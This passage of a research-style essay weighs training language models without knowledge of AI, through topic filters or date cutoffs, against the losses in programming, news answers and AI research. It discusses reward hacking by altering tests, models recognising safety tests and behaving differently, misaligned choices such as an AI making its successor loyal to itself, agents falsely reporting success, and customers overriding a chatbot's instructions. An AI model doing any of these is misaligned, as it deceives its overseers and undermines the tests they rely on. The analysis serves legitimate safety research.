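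However, an automatic quality rater described in *SampleMix* (2025) scored arXiv papers and books higher than other sources. Those scores reflect how good the text looks, and the raw papers in the experiment by Qin and colleagues presumably looked good too. Together, these studies make it unlikely that removing machine-learning papers would do much damage to general ability. They don't settle the question for the strongest models, and they provide little evidence about programming.

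### How much text a developer would lose

Millidge also considers the objection that good text is running out and that developers can't spare any. Scientific papers are only a small part of the supply. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training*, collected 1.8 million arXiv papers in all subjects from 2006 to January 2026. Removing references, appendices and low-quality papers left about 30 billion tokens. That is roughly 0.12% of the 25.25 trillion tokens the Marin project started with, and machine learning is only one of the subjects on arXiv.

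The proportions are similar in other collections. The one described in *Olmix* (2026) has about 21 billion tokens from arXiv, compared with 427 billion from web pages on science, mathematics and technology and 424 billion from PDF files on science and technology. Those PDFs probably include some machine-learning papers, so a developer who deleted only the arXiv text would leave part of the literature in place.

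A source can matter more than its share of the total suggests, because developers often use their best text more heavily near the end of training. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), arXiv papers made up 0.5% of the pretraining mixture. Three of the six mixtures the team considered for midtraining raised that share to about 5%. The other three left arXiv out, so the team thought it reasonable to try midtraining without the papers.

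Filtering web pages would remove far more text than filtering papers. If the blocklist that Tice and colleagues used flagged the same share of Marin's text as it did of their own data, it would remove about 2.3 trillion tokens, nearly 80 times as much as all the arXiv papers that Xu and colleagues collected. The share would probably be higher today, because the web pages in DCLM date from before 2023 and people have written a great deal about AI since then.

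Scarcity of text is therefore a weak objection to removing papers, but a stronger one to removing every web page that mentions AI. The experiment is mildly reassuring even about web pages, because the filtered model did about as well as the unfiltered model on general tests after second copies of other documents replaced about a tenth of its distinct pretraining text. A more precise filter would also remove less text, since many of the pages the blocklist caught had little to do with AI.

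### Whether a model needs to read about AI to behave well

Tice and colleagues found a benefit to weigh against these losses. They wrote 4,174 questions that each put an AI in a difficult situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, meaning it goes against what the AI's developers intend. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before post-training. Choosing at random would give 50%.

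| Training data | Questions from articles | Questions from a textbook |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |
| Filtered, plus text about well-behaved AI | 4% | 4% |

The added text made up about 1% of the training data and worked far better than filtering. In many of these documents, an AI considers the misaligned action and decides against it. The team wrote documents to match the questions from articles but none to match the textbook questions, to see whether the effect would carry over. It did, although one reader suspected that much of the improvement came from the questions being so similar to the documents.

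Post-training narrowed the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models. When the prompt described the model as helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions and the filtered one on 28%. When the added text was used throughout training, the rates were 9% for the unfiltered model and 7% for the filtered one. When it was used only in the short extra stage, the filtered model did slightly worse than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues conclude that filtering adds too little to justify the work and the risk of losing useful text.

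For a developer who wants a model to be ignorant of itself, however, the added text is a poor substitute. The documents describe AIs that face deception, shutdown and oversight, so a model trained on them becomes better behaved but also learns more about its own situation. Either change might explain why it behaves well in a safety test.

The filter may also remove something a model needs. After Tice and colleagues posted early results on the Alignment Forum on 21 December 2025, a reader there argued that such a filter deletes most of what people have written about whether an AI's actions are good or bad. The reader gave the example of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training without doing the task properly, for instance by altering the tests that check its program.

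A model that has never read about reward hacking would probably try it less often. But training tasks have flaws, so the model is likely to find a trick that works eventually, and training will then reinforce it. A model that has read about reward hacking has some basis for treating the trick as a known fault of training with limited implications. Without that context, the reader argued, training on the trick is more likely to make the model misaligned in other ways, and the model is less likely to correct itself. This would make the model less useful as well as less safe, because users don't want a programming assistant that passes tests by changing them.

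Consistent with this argument, the filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one before post-training on questions that measure narcissism, psychopathy and a tendency to manipulate people. Tice and colleagues suspect that it had learned too little about how an AI system should behave, which pushed its answers towards chance. However, the filtered model chose fewer misaligned actions than the unfiltered one, both before and after post-training. The prediction about reward hacking remains untested because the team did not use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, where such hacking is common.

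One of the researchers replied that the team did not expect to recommend filtering out AI discourse, mainly because a filtered model would probably become much worse at reasoning about AI. It would then give policymakers and the public poor advice about the risks of very powerful systems, and would be less useful for alignment research. The seven general tests could not have detected this direct loss. The researcher preferred to keep the ordinary text and add good examples.

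The published paper says selective filtering may still be worthwhile in some cases. Geodesic Research, the organisation behind the experiment, later ran a trial with Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They removed a narrower set of text and found that the model kept its general machine-learning knowledge.

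## Programming help without knowledge of machine learning

Nobody seems to have tested how well a model without machine-learning knowledge can program. The best evidence comes from tests of ordinary models on libraries they don't know, and from models trained only on text older than the computer. (A library is a collection of ready-made functions that programmers build on.)

### Three kinds of programming work

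Most software, such as a payroll system or a shop's website, has no AI in it. Some software calls an AI service, sending text to a model that another company runs and using the reply. Far fewer programmers build and train models. A model without machine-learning knowledge should write software with no AI in it about as well as a model with that knowledge. It would need help to write software that calls an AI service, and it would lack most of the knowledge needed to train a model.

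Few software projects involve AI, by a simple count. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, had 630 million projects in 2025, and 4.3 million of them, about 0.7%, were AI projects, according to It's FOSS's *GitHub's 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends*. But many projects on GitHub are abandoned or trivial. For *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) examined roughly 70,000 lists of required libraries from Python projects that at least ten users had starred. At least 8% of the lists included PyTorch, a leading library for neural networks. Python is the main language for AI, so the share across all languages is probably lower.

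Neither figure separates programs that call an AI service from programs that train a model. GitHub's *What the fastest-growing tools reveal about how software is being built* reports that the number of projects tagged as AI grew in a year by 51% in Python, to 582,000, and by 78% in TypeScript, to 86,000. Programmers use TypeScript mostly for websites and apps and rarely train models in it, so the number of programs that call AI services may be growing faster than the number that train models.

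The lists of required libraries came only from public projects, but about 82% of the code on GitHub is private, according to heise online's *GitHub*. No published figures seem to divide the use of coding assistants in this way. People who use an assistant may also be more likely than other programmers to be building something with AI. A reasonable guess is that a few per cent of programming work involves AI, and that the share is rising.

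### How missing knowledge breaks a program

Like a programmer unfamiliar with the tools, a model ignorant of machine learning could rewrite what an existing library already does, call a function in a way that worked only in an older version, or wrongly assume that an AI service always gives the same answer to the same question.

Researchers have mostly studied outdated function calls, because ordinary models make them too. A model's training data mixes code written for many versions of a library, and nothing in training forces the model to keep the versions apart. *LibEvoBench* tests this on 29 versions of PyTorch and the numerical libraries NumPy and SciPy. The model has to fill in a missing function call in real code, name a function from its description, or recall which inputs a function takes. Cipollone and colleagues compared functions that stayed the same across all versions with functions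 that were added, removed or altered. The table shows average scores as percentages.

| Model | Unchanged functions | Changed functions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 |

Telling the models which version to use did not help. Describing what the missing function should do, without naming it, raised scores on the fill-in task by 10 to 20 points. When a model chose the wrong function, it often chose a real one from the same library. Such code may run without an error that would prompt the model to look anything up. The main tests allowed no tools and no extended reasoning. Reasoning raised the scores of three models, but their results on changed functions still fell behind at the same rate in newer versions.

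*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tested models by running the code they wrote for 328 Python problems, each tied to a particular version of one of 26 libraries. In one problem, the model had to draw a chart with version 0.13.0 of Seaborn, and GPT-4o mini used a setting that this version had replaced. The best models solved 48% to 51% of the problems. They did worst on newly added features, where success ranged from 25% to 50%. Current models are much stronger, but a model that had never read about AI might have similar trouble with AI libraries, because every function in them would be new to it.

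### How much documentation restores

Misra and colleagues also let models search 536 pages of documentation. GPT-4.1 improved from 48.5% to 58.5%, even though the search found only about half of the relevant pages. Showing a model the error from a failed test and letting it try again usually helped more, and improved GPT-4.1 mini from 44% to 68%. An ignorant model that can run its code could therefore correct some of its mistakes without being told anything about AI.

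Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* describes a case closer to complete ignorance. Vercel, which makes the website framework Next.js, tested coding agents on Next.js functions too new to be in their training data.

| Help available | Tasks passed |
| --- | --- |
| No documentation | 53% |
| Documentation the agent could open | 53% |
| The same, with an instruction to open it | 79% |
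| An index of the documentation always in view | 100% |

The optional documentation made no difference overall, and the agent did not open it in 56% of cases. When the index was already in view, the agent did not have to decide whether to look for help.

Google ran a similar test on its own AI service. Schmid and McDonald (2026), in *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills*, point out that Google's models are trained without knowledge of themselves. They gave the models 117 requests for programs that call Gemini, including chatbots. Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeded on 6.8% of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 28.2% to 96.6% with a short guide and access to the documentation, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap*. An answer failed only if it used one of Google's old libraries, so the test measured whether the model picked the right library,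 not whether the program worked.

McDonald gave more detail in a June 2026 talk, transcribed in Conffab's *Building SDKs in the Agentic Era*. The Gemini 2.5 models had never seen the new library and scored zero without the guide. They wrote code for the old library, and some of it called a model Google had already shut down. With the guide, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached about 50%. It rose to 70% after the team removed links to two specifications of more than 80,000 tokens each, so too much documentation can evidently hurt a weaker model. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored about 90% with the guide and over 70% without it, partly because Google had started to include the library in post-training.

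Companies already sell models that know little about the companies' own services, and a page or two of instructions fills much of the gap. But all these models already knew what a language model was, and only needed instructions for a new way to call one. A model ignorant of machine learning would also need an explanation of prompts, tokens and why answers vary. A few thousand words could probably cover the basics, though nobody has tested this.

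The model also has to read the documentation. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) describes a test in which agents were asked to use a particular library and, in 24% of trials, never opened the library's files. At a higher effort setting, one model read 15 of the files instead of 2, and its pass rate rose from 51.4% to 84.5%. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) found that, in 557 real sessions, agents turned to documentation first after only 5.4% of failures. An ignorant model might look things up more often, because it is easier to notice that a library is completely unfamiliar than that a memory of it is outdated. But Vercel's agents often didn't open the documentation even for functions they had never seen, so a developer should keep it in the model's context.

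### Programming by models trained on old text

A much more extreme case is a model that has never seen a computer program. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter "vintage" language model that they trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design on web pages, which include some code.

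They tested several such pairs of models, of different sizes, on writing short Python functions. The prompt included a few finished functions as examples, and each model had 100 tries at each problem. The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, although they improved slowly with more training compute. The vintage models solved only problems that needed a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and the vintage model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

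That is impressive for a model whose training text predates digital computers, but it has no practical use. Some of the gap may come from poor scans of old books, which make training less efficient. Still, the gap suggests that general skill with language and numbers cannot replace having seen a lot of code, at least for a model of this size.

A model that already knows how to program is in a much better position. *Evaluating In-Context Learning of Libraries for Code Generation* (2023) describes a test in which models had to learn Isabelle, a language for writing mathematical proofs, from the prompt. The researchers replaced its keywords with random strings so that the models could not rely on memory. The models still learned to use it to some extent from examples, and the GPT models had some success with descriptions alone. A model that lacks only machine-learning knowledge would already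 know Python when given an AI library, and would have to learn some new functions and what they are for.

Further training can also add a skill that was missing from pretraining. In *talkie-1930-coder*, ricdomolm trained the vintage model on 100,000 records of agents fixing software. It then solved 4.48% of 446 real programming tasks, while the modern twin solved 5.75% after the same training. The difference may be due to chance, and both results are very poor, so the test is weak evidence about strong models. But the vintage model progressed from writing one-line functions to repairing a few real programs, and nearly matched the twin, which was pretrained on web text. A developer could probably teach an ignorant model to use AI libraries in much the same way, though the model would lose some of its ignorance.

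### Whether other programming would suffer

Filtering out machine-learning projects would also remove the ordinary code in them. This could weaken a model's reasoning if training on code helps models reason, as Millidge thinks it may. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) reports that a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained partly on code did better on reasoning tasks than a model five times its size trained without code.

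Later results are less consistent. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) lists several studies that found gains, while *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) also mentions one that found none on tasks drawn from psychology. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares training mixtures with 25%, 35% and 45% code. Among models with 1 billion parameters, those trained on more code scored better on questions about social situations and worse on questions about the physical world.

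All these studies changed the total amount of code, which a machine-learning filter would hardly affect. Suppose code makes up 30% of a training set and the filter deletes 8% of that code. Code then makes up about 28% of what remains, and the developer can add other code to replace the deleted code. Removing machine-learning code would matter only if that code were unusually useful for learning to reason, and there is no evidence that it is. In *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* (2026), further training on text such as bug reports and developers' discussions brought existing models only small and mostly inconclusive gains, even on tasks about such text. This suggests that one specialised slice adds little to a broad training set, though the evidence is indirect for machine-learning code.

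The damage would more likely fall on numerical programming in Python. PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy often appear in the same projects, so a filter that deleted every project using PyTorch would also delete many good examples of NumPy code, which engineers and statisticians need for work unrelated to AI. Graphics-chip programming would suffer too, since so much of that code now serves neural networks. A developer could limit the loss by deleting only the files that use a machine-learning library. The remaining files would still contain some clues about machine learning, such as a function named after the training step that calls it.

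### Building a customer-service chatbot

Suppose a furniture shop wants a chatbot that answers customers' questions from its manuals and returns policy. In the usual design, a program searches the documents for relevant passages and sends them with the question to a language model, which writes the reply. The shop's programmer asks a coding assistant to build the chatbot. The assistant programs as well as today's best models but has read nothing about AI. Nobody has run this test, so the table gives a judgement of how the assistant would do at each step.

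| Step | Likely result |
| --- | --- |
| Extract the text from web pages and PDF files | Can do |
| Cut the text into passages of a suitable length | Can do with documentation |
| Index the passages so that a search can match their meaning | Can do with documentation |
| Send the question and passages to the AI service | Can do with documentation |
| Carry the conversation from one message to the next | Can do with documentation |
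| Stop the chatbot from inventing answers | Probably wrong |
| Stop customers from overriding the shop's instructions | Probably wrong |
| Test whether the answers are good enough | Probably wrong |
| Build the web page, the login and the transfer to a human | Can do |

For the index, programmers commonly use an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The assistant wouldn't think of this on its own and would probably build a keyword search. That would work when a customer used the manual's words, but might fail when someone asked about a "wobbly couch" and the manual discussed an unstable sofa. Given documentation, the assistant could build the embedding search, because comparing lists of numbers is ordinary mathematics, but getting good results takes more judgement. The search that Misra and colleagues built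 for their documentation test used an embedding model and still missed about half of the relevant pages.

The three steps marked "probably wrong" depend on knowing how language models behave. A database returns nothing when it has no matching record, but a language model may produce a confident answer about a guarantee that doesn't exist. An assistant that had never read about this would see no need to make the chatbot quote its source or reply that it has no answer.

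A customer could also tell the chatbot to ignore its instructions and promise a refund. Experienced programmers prevent a similar attack on databases by keeping commands strictly separate from data. The assistant would probably try the same defence, but a language model receives its instructions and the customer's message as one stream of text, so the separation isn't reliable. The assistant would probably test the chatbot by checking each reply against a fixed correct answer, which rejects good replies that use different words.

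The finished chatbot could therefore look fine in a demonstration and fail with real customers. The loss is not permanent, because a written guide could include a sentence or two of warning about each of these problems. But the assistant would learn from the guide that language models invent facts and that developers test them with sample questions. A self-ignorant model is meant to lack this sort of knowledge, although it would still have to realise that these facts also apply to itself.

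How much goes wrong depends on how much the filter removes. A model that lacked only the details of safety tests could do the whole job. A model that lacked AI discourse but had technical knowledge might make some of these mistakes, because news stories and blog posts are often where people report that chatbots invented answers or were manipulated.

Training a model would be much harder for the assistant than calling one. With PyTorch's documentation, it could write a training program that runs, but when the trained model performed badly, the assistant would have little idea why. Training models is a small part of ordinary programming work but a large part of the work of models that do AI research.

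### Agents that direct other agents

Coding agents increasingly have to deal with language models even when the software they write has no AI in it. An agent on a long job may hand parts of it to other agents. It can also read only a limited amount of text at once, so it has to write down what it will need later. Instruction files for agents and agents' own working notes accounted for 60.5% of all documentation use in the 557 sessions covered by *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*. Agents wrote these files almost as often as they read them.

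Much of this resembles managing people. A good brief for a contractor states the goal, includes the necessary background and explains how to check the result, and a model could learn that from books on management. Other parts are specific to language models. An agent may start a new task without any information from the conversation that led to it. Irrelevant text can make its work worse, as Google found with the long specifications. Small changes in wording also matter. In one of Vercel's tests, an agent told to read the documentation first missed a necessary change elsewhere in the project, while an agent told to explore the project first made that change.

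The developer could write these points into the software that runs the agents as plain rules, such as "include all the background in every request". The software could also shorten the record of a long job automatically, so the agent wouldn't need to understand why its space was limited. Simple delegation would probably still work well under such rules, but an agent that didn't understand the reasons for them would be worse at unusual problems, such as working out why another agent keeps reporting success on work it hasn't finished.

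The larger difficulty is that the agent would learn about itself from its working environment. Next.js now includes its full documentation in the package programmers install, because agents often fail to recognise when they need it. A later version adds a notice to each project warning agents that the framework may "differ from your training data". A developer could reword that notice for a self-ignorant model, perhaps to say only that the framework has changed. But the model would also encounter similar notices in many other companies' software, along with instruction files addressed to AI agents by name, and no developer could reword them all.

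## Current events, recent technology and questions about AI

Much of the news now involves AI, though few programming tasks do. Reporters covering jobs ask whether companies still need junior staff. Schools argue over whether pupils may use chatbots, candidates for office take sides on data centres, power companies plan for the electricity those centres need, and share prices move with spending on AI chips.

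A subject filter, which deletes only text about AI, leaves gaps in many of these stories. A date cutoff removes the stories entirely.

### Stopping the training data at a date

A date cutoff needs no definition of AI, no blocklist and no classifier. A page that a web crawler saved in 2019 can't mention an event of 2020. Economists and other researchers train models this way to test forecasts with models that weren't trained on later events. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several families of these models, including TiMaGPT (twelve small models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022) and ChronoGPT (one version for each year from 1999 to 2024).

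Dates are less reliable for older text. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. It still gave answers about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The team traced both to journals whose recorded date was the year the series began. Levine and colleagues' 1930 model has knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany. But such leaks are rare. Even by a lenient standard, none of the historical models that Luo and colleagues tested could describe more than 0.9% of events from after its cutoff. For recent cutoffs, a developer can use *LLMLagBench* (2025), a set of 1,713 questions about five years of news, to find when a model's knowledge drops off.

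The loss in capability depends on how early the cutoff date is. Luo and colleagues compared historical models with two ordinary ones on school science questions (ARC-Easy) and on choosing what is likely to happen next (HellaSwag). Random guessing would score about 25% on each test.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters (billions) | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 | 36.7% | 32.3% |
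| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 | 43.3% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 55.8% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 | 50.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | 77.4% | 65.9% |

The 1930 model needed eight times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL to perform about as well. Some of the gap comes from the tests. When Luo and colleagues rewrote HellaSwag questions in old-fashioned prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%. Levine and colleagues found that removing questions about things unknown in 1930 roughly halved the gap between their model and its modern twin. The two models did similarly well on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

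A recent cutoff reduces capability much less. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained a model of 4 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of web text in date order, saving a copy at the end of each year's text from 2013 to 2024. The 2024 copy averaged 58.1% on seven tests of common sense and science, compared with 69.2% for Gemma-3-4B and 66.1% for LLaMA-7B, neither of which had a date limit. Kelly and colleagues attribute the gap mostly to the smaller scale of their training. The date limit certainly can't explain the gap with LLaMA-7B, which came out in 2023 and so was trained on text that ended earlier than the 2024 copy's. The experiment can't isolate the effect of a 2013 cutoff, because the early copies had also trained on much less text.

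A cutoff early enough to exclude most of modern machine learning, such as the end of 2011, would create a serious shortage of text. FineWeb, the 15-trillion-token collection that Kelly and colleagues used, starts in 2013, so a developer would have to build a new collection from older pages.

### What models know about events after their cutoff

Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, generated 31,510 questions from daily news between January 2020 and December 2024 and tested eight models on them. Over that period, average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true-or-false questions and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple-choice questions. Refusals, which counted as wrong answers, caused some of the drop. GPT-4, which had a knowledge cutoff of April 2023, got 66.8% of the multiple-choice questions right for 2022 and 51.6% for 2024. When the researchers supplied the article containing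 the answer, accuracy rose to around 90%, but most models still did worse on later articles.

Newer models have the same limitation. For *LiveNewsBench* (2026), Zhang, McKeown and Muresan wrote harder questions about the news of November and December 2025. Without internet access, leading models answered between 10% and 21.5% of them correctly. Some of the correct answers were good guesses. When asked which US agency had struck a dock in Venezuela, several models named the CIA, which has a long history of covert operations abroad.

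Guessing also makes it harder to check whether a model is ignorant. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, gave models a date and asked about economic growth at that time. Some models that could not have read the answer still scored up to 0.64, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. A developer testing for self-ignorance should therefore compare the model with one that certainly never saw the text, rather than with chance.

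A date cutoff seems to harm a model's reasoning less than its knowledge of facts. *Test of Time* (2025) found no drop in performance after the cutoff when eight models answered research-level questions in mathematics and physics from a 26-month period. On a financial prediction task in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), even the models with the earliest cutoffs did well. Still, the missing facts can matter a great deal. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, 62 of them about the official labels of medicines. Filtering out text about AI would keep almost all such facts, so it is a much better choice than a date cutoff for a general-purpose model.

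### Why fewer Americans are studying computer science

US undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by 12.4% at four-year colleges and 12.3% at two-year colleges in autumn 2026, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6%, and enrolment in health subjects rose by 6.2% at four-year colleges. The Center does not explain the decline in computing enrolment.

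Newspapers and magazines have suggested several causes. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) names the cost of college, limits on federal loans to graduate students, and uncertainty about technology careers because of AI. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) reports that companies have slowed hiring of junior software developers. MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) describes enrollment growing rapidly and then falling. At the University of Tennessee, for example, the number of computer-science undergraduates rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then fell 17% in a year.

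The table gives a judgement of what two models without web search could tell a school-leaver who asks why enrolment fell. One model was trained on everything except text about AI, and the other was trained on nothing written after 2021.

| Part of the answer | No text about AI | No text after 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enrolment fell by more than 12% | Yes | No |
| Health subjects grew | Yes | No |
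| Colleges had expanded computer science quickly | Yes | Only up to 2021 |
| Companies are hiring fewer junior developers | Only from reports that don't mention AI | No |
| Students may fear that AI will do the work | No | No |

The model with the date cutoff might answer that it has no figures for 2026, or that enrolment may not have fallen at all, since the numbers were still rising in 2021. Either answer would give the student a reason to look elsewhere. The filtered model would give a more convincing answer about overexpansion, weak hiring and the appeal of nursing. It might add the limits on graduate loans, although these can hardly explain a fall among undergraduates. It would leave out an explanation that appears in much of the press coverage, and it would have no way to detect the omission.

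The enrolment figures show a decline but not its cause, so AI may not be the main reason. An ordinary model could tell the student that people disagree about the cause and discuss whether AI is likely to affect a programming career. The filtered model could do neither, and the student probably cares more about the career than about the statistics.

A document filter would delete the whole EDU Ledger article because one of its three explanations mentions AI, while a token filter could keep the other two.

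### Looking up what is missing

With web search, either model could find the missing explanation in seconds. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek V3.2 improved from 10% to 84.5% when it could search up to five times and open up to five pages. Results depended heavily on the search software. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% with the researchers' software but 40% with Anthropic's, while GPT-5.2 improved from 74% to 90% with OpenAI's.

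Walters and colleagues found similar gains from search. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, correctly answered 23.3% of their questions about facts that had changed without search and 91.8% with it. The remaining errors often came from reading too little. When asked in August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was head of PayPal, Luna ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and said yes, though Enrique Lores had taken over in March. Across the models tested, answers were out of date 6.4% of the time when the model read only the extracts in the search results, and 1.3% of the time when it opened a page and cited it.

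A model can also repeat an outdated fact from its training after reading a page that gives the current one. Walters and colleagues examined the internal workings of three models that named a footballer's previous club even though the text they were given stated the current one. In two of them, the current club ranked above the previous one until the last few layers, where the order reversed. A model that had never read about AI would have no outdated facts about AI to repeat, so it might make this mistake less often on that subject. A model with an early date cutoff would have outdated facts on almost every subject.

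Ordinary users have encountered many such errors. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked four assistants' answers about the news. According to the union's press release, 20% of the answers contained major inaccuracies, including outdated information. Today's models are stronger, but the study shows that search doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

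Searching is cheap for a single question. Anthropic charged $10 per 1,000 searches when it launched its search tool in May 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Introducing web search on the Anthropic API*). Anthropic's *Web search tool* says a single fact usually takes one to three searches and a comparison can take ten or more, so at that price the fee would be between one cent and about ten cents. The model must also process the results, and in Anthropic's example, a question about one person's date of birth uses 6,039 input tokens.

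Users may mind the delay more than the price. In *FinRetrieval* (2026), agents using extended reasoning took 25 to 45 seconds per question to look up financial data. On the longer medical tasks in *MedProbeBench* (2026), models with search took 35 to 114 seconds, and a specialised research agent took 362 seconds.

It is harder to get the model to search when it needs to. Claude searches when a question depends on recent or changing information, and answers from memory when the subject seems settled. The enrolment question mentions a recent event, so it would probably trigger a search. But suppose a teacher asks how to set an essay that pupils can't cheat on. A model trained without any information about chatbots would treat the subject as settled, and might recommend checking for copied passages. The developer could make the model search before every answer, but that would make answers slower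 and more expensive for every user, even though the gaps in the model's knowledge affect only some questions.

Search also undoes some of the ignorance. The model might read in an article about the enrolment fall that AI systems now write software. If the model is writing software at the time, that is a strong clue to what it is. The model loses the clue when the conversation ends, unless it keeps notes. Developers can block chosen websites in Anthropic's search tool, but general newspapers cover AI too. Another program could delete every passage about AI from the results before the model reads them, but the model needs those passages to answer the enrolment question fully.

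A developer could allow search in ordinary use and switch it off for safety tests. But the developer would then be testing an ignorant model, while customers would be using one that may have just read about AI. Good behaviour in the tests would therefore be weaker evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

### Questions about the assistant itself

Users ask an assistant what it can do, when they should distrust it and what happens to their data. Even an ordinary model can't reliably learn many of these answers from training text, because products change after training ends. For instance, Anthropic's documentation lists search features that work with only some Claude models. An arrangement under which Anthropic retains no customer data can cover basic web search, but not certain models or the version of search that filters results with code. A company has to supply such details whether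 or not the model knows about AI, so self-ignorance reduces its capability only slightly here.

The company would also have to tell the model what it is. A model that had read millions of conversations between people, and none involving a machine, might well claim to be a person. A few sentences could prevent this and cover the most common questions by saying that the assistant is a computer program, that it sometimes states false things confidently, and that users should check names, figures and quotations. These sentences would reveal a basic fact about the model's situation without revealing how developers test it.

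Short instructions would work less well when a user asks a follow-up question. A lawyer who finds the assistant has invented a court case may ask why it did so, whether asking again would help, and which of its other answers are likely to be wrong. The assistant could repeat that it makes mistakes, but it would have to guess why. A longer guide could explain the reasons, but it would also teach the model some machine learning, as a guide to building chatbots would.

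### Advice on AI policy

The loss is greatest for people who want advice about AI itself. *Alignment Pretraining* gives this as the reason for not expecting to recommend removing all discussion of AI. Suppose a legislator asks whether the law should require companies to test their models before release. Given the text of a bill, a self-ignorant model could summarise it, point out vague wording and compare it with the rules for approving medicines. It would struggle to say how much a passed test proves, because that depends partly on whether models can recognise tests and behave differently in them, which the developer wants the model not to know.

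Search would help with facts but would not replace background knowledge of the subject. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that giving models recent news improved some forecasts and worsened others, partly because the models relied too much on rumours and the latest events. A model with no other knowledge of AI would have little basis for judging the articles it found.

The narrowest filter, which removes only the details of particular tests and oversight methods, would avoid most of these losses because few users ask how a particular company's tests work.

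## AI research and its automation

The companies that train frontier models also use them for AI research, the use that a broad filter would damage most directly. Some of this work, such as tidying up a slow program, needs little machine-learning knowledge, but judging whether a result will hold in a larger model needs a great deal.

### What each step of a project needs

Suppose a team wants to know whether a language model learns faster when it reads easy documents before difficult ones. The table gives a judgement of what machine-learning knowledge adds at each step of the study and what could best replace it.

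| Step | What the knowledge adds | Best substitute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the question | What others have tried, and which problems matter | Supplied papers, in part |
| Designing the experiment | What else could produce the same result | General reasoning and a guide |
| Writing the code | The usual libraries and methods | Documentation, trial and error |
| Running it | The signs of a training run going wrong | Written rules |
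| Reading the results | Whether a gain is real and will last | Statistics, in part |
| Deciding what to do next | A sense of which ideas usually work out | Very little |

General reasoning helps most with designing the experiment. Changing one thing at a time works as well for neural networks as for medicines, but some mistakes are specific to neural networks. For example, the learning rate sets how much each training step changes the model, and the best rate may differ between the two reading orders. If the team uses the same rate for both, one order may do better only because the rate suits it. A short guide could warn an ignorant model about this and a dozen similar mistakes.

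Supplying a model with papers helps it less in choosing a research question. The model could search for earlier studies of easy-first training and learn what they found. But researchers seldom publish failed ideas, and Qin and colleagues think experts leave most of their reasoning out of papers. A newcomer who has read a hundred papers may still not know which of them other researchers no longer believe.

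Interpreting the results requires both statistics and experience. If the model trained on easy documents first scores one point higher, statistics can show how often chance would produce a gap of that size. The team must also judge whether the gain would persist in a model a hundred times larger, and whether the easy documents simply resembled the test. Those judgements depend on having seen many similar gains disappear.

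Trial and error can replace a lot of this knowledge when each trial takes little time and computing power. A hundred ten-minute runs take about 17 hours, while a hundred two-week runs take almost four years, or a hundred times as many computers if they run in parallel. An ignorant model could therefore rediscover good settings for a tiny network within a day, but nobody would let it learn that way on a frontier training run.

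The weak steps also limit how much the strong ones can speed up research. Thomas Kwa, writing about how much AI had sped up Anthropic's researchers, points out that faster coding stops helping once the other work becomes the bottleneck. If coding takes five days of a ten-day project, even instant coding would make the project only twice as fast. A model that wrote excellent code but left people to design and interpret the experiments would face the same limit.

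### Speeding up a training program

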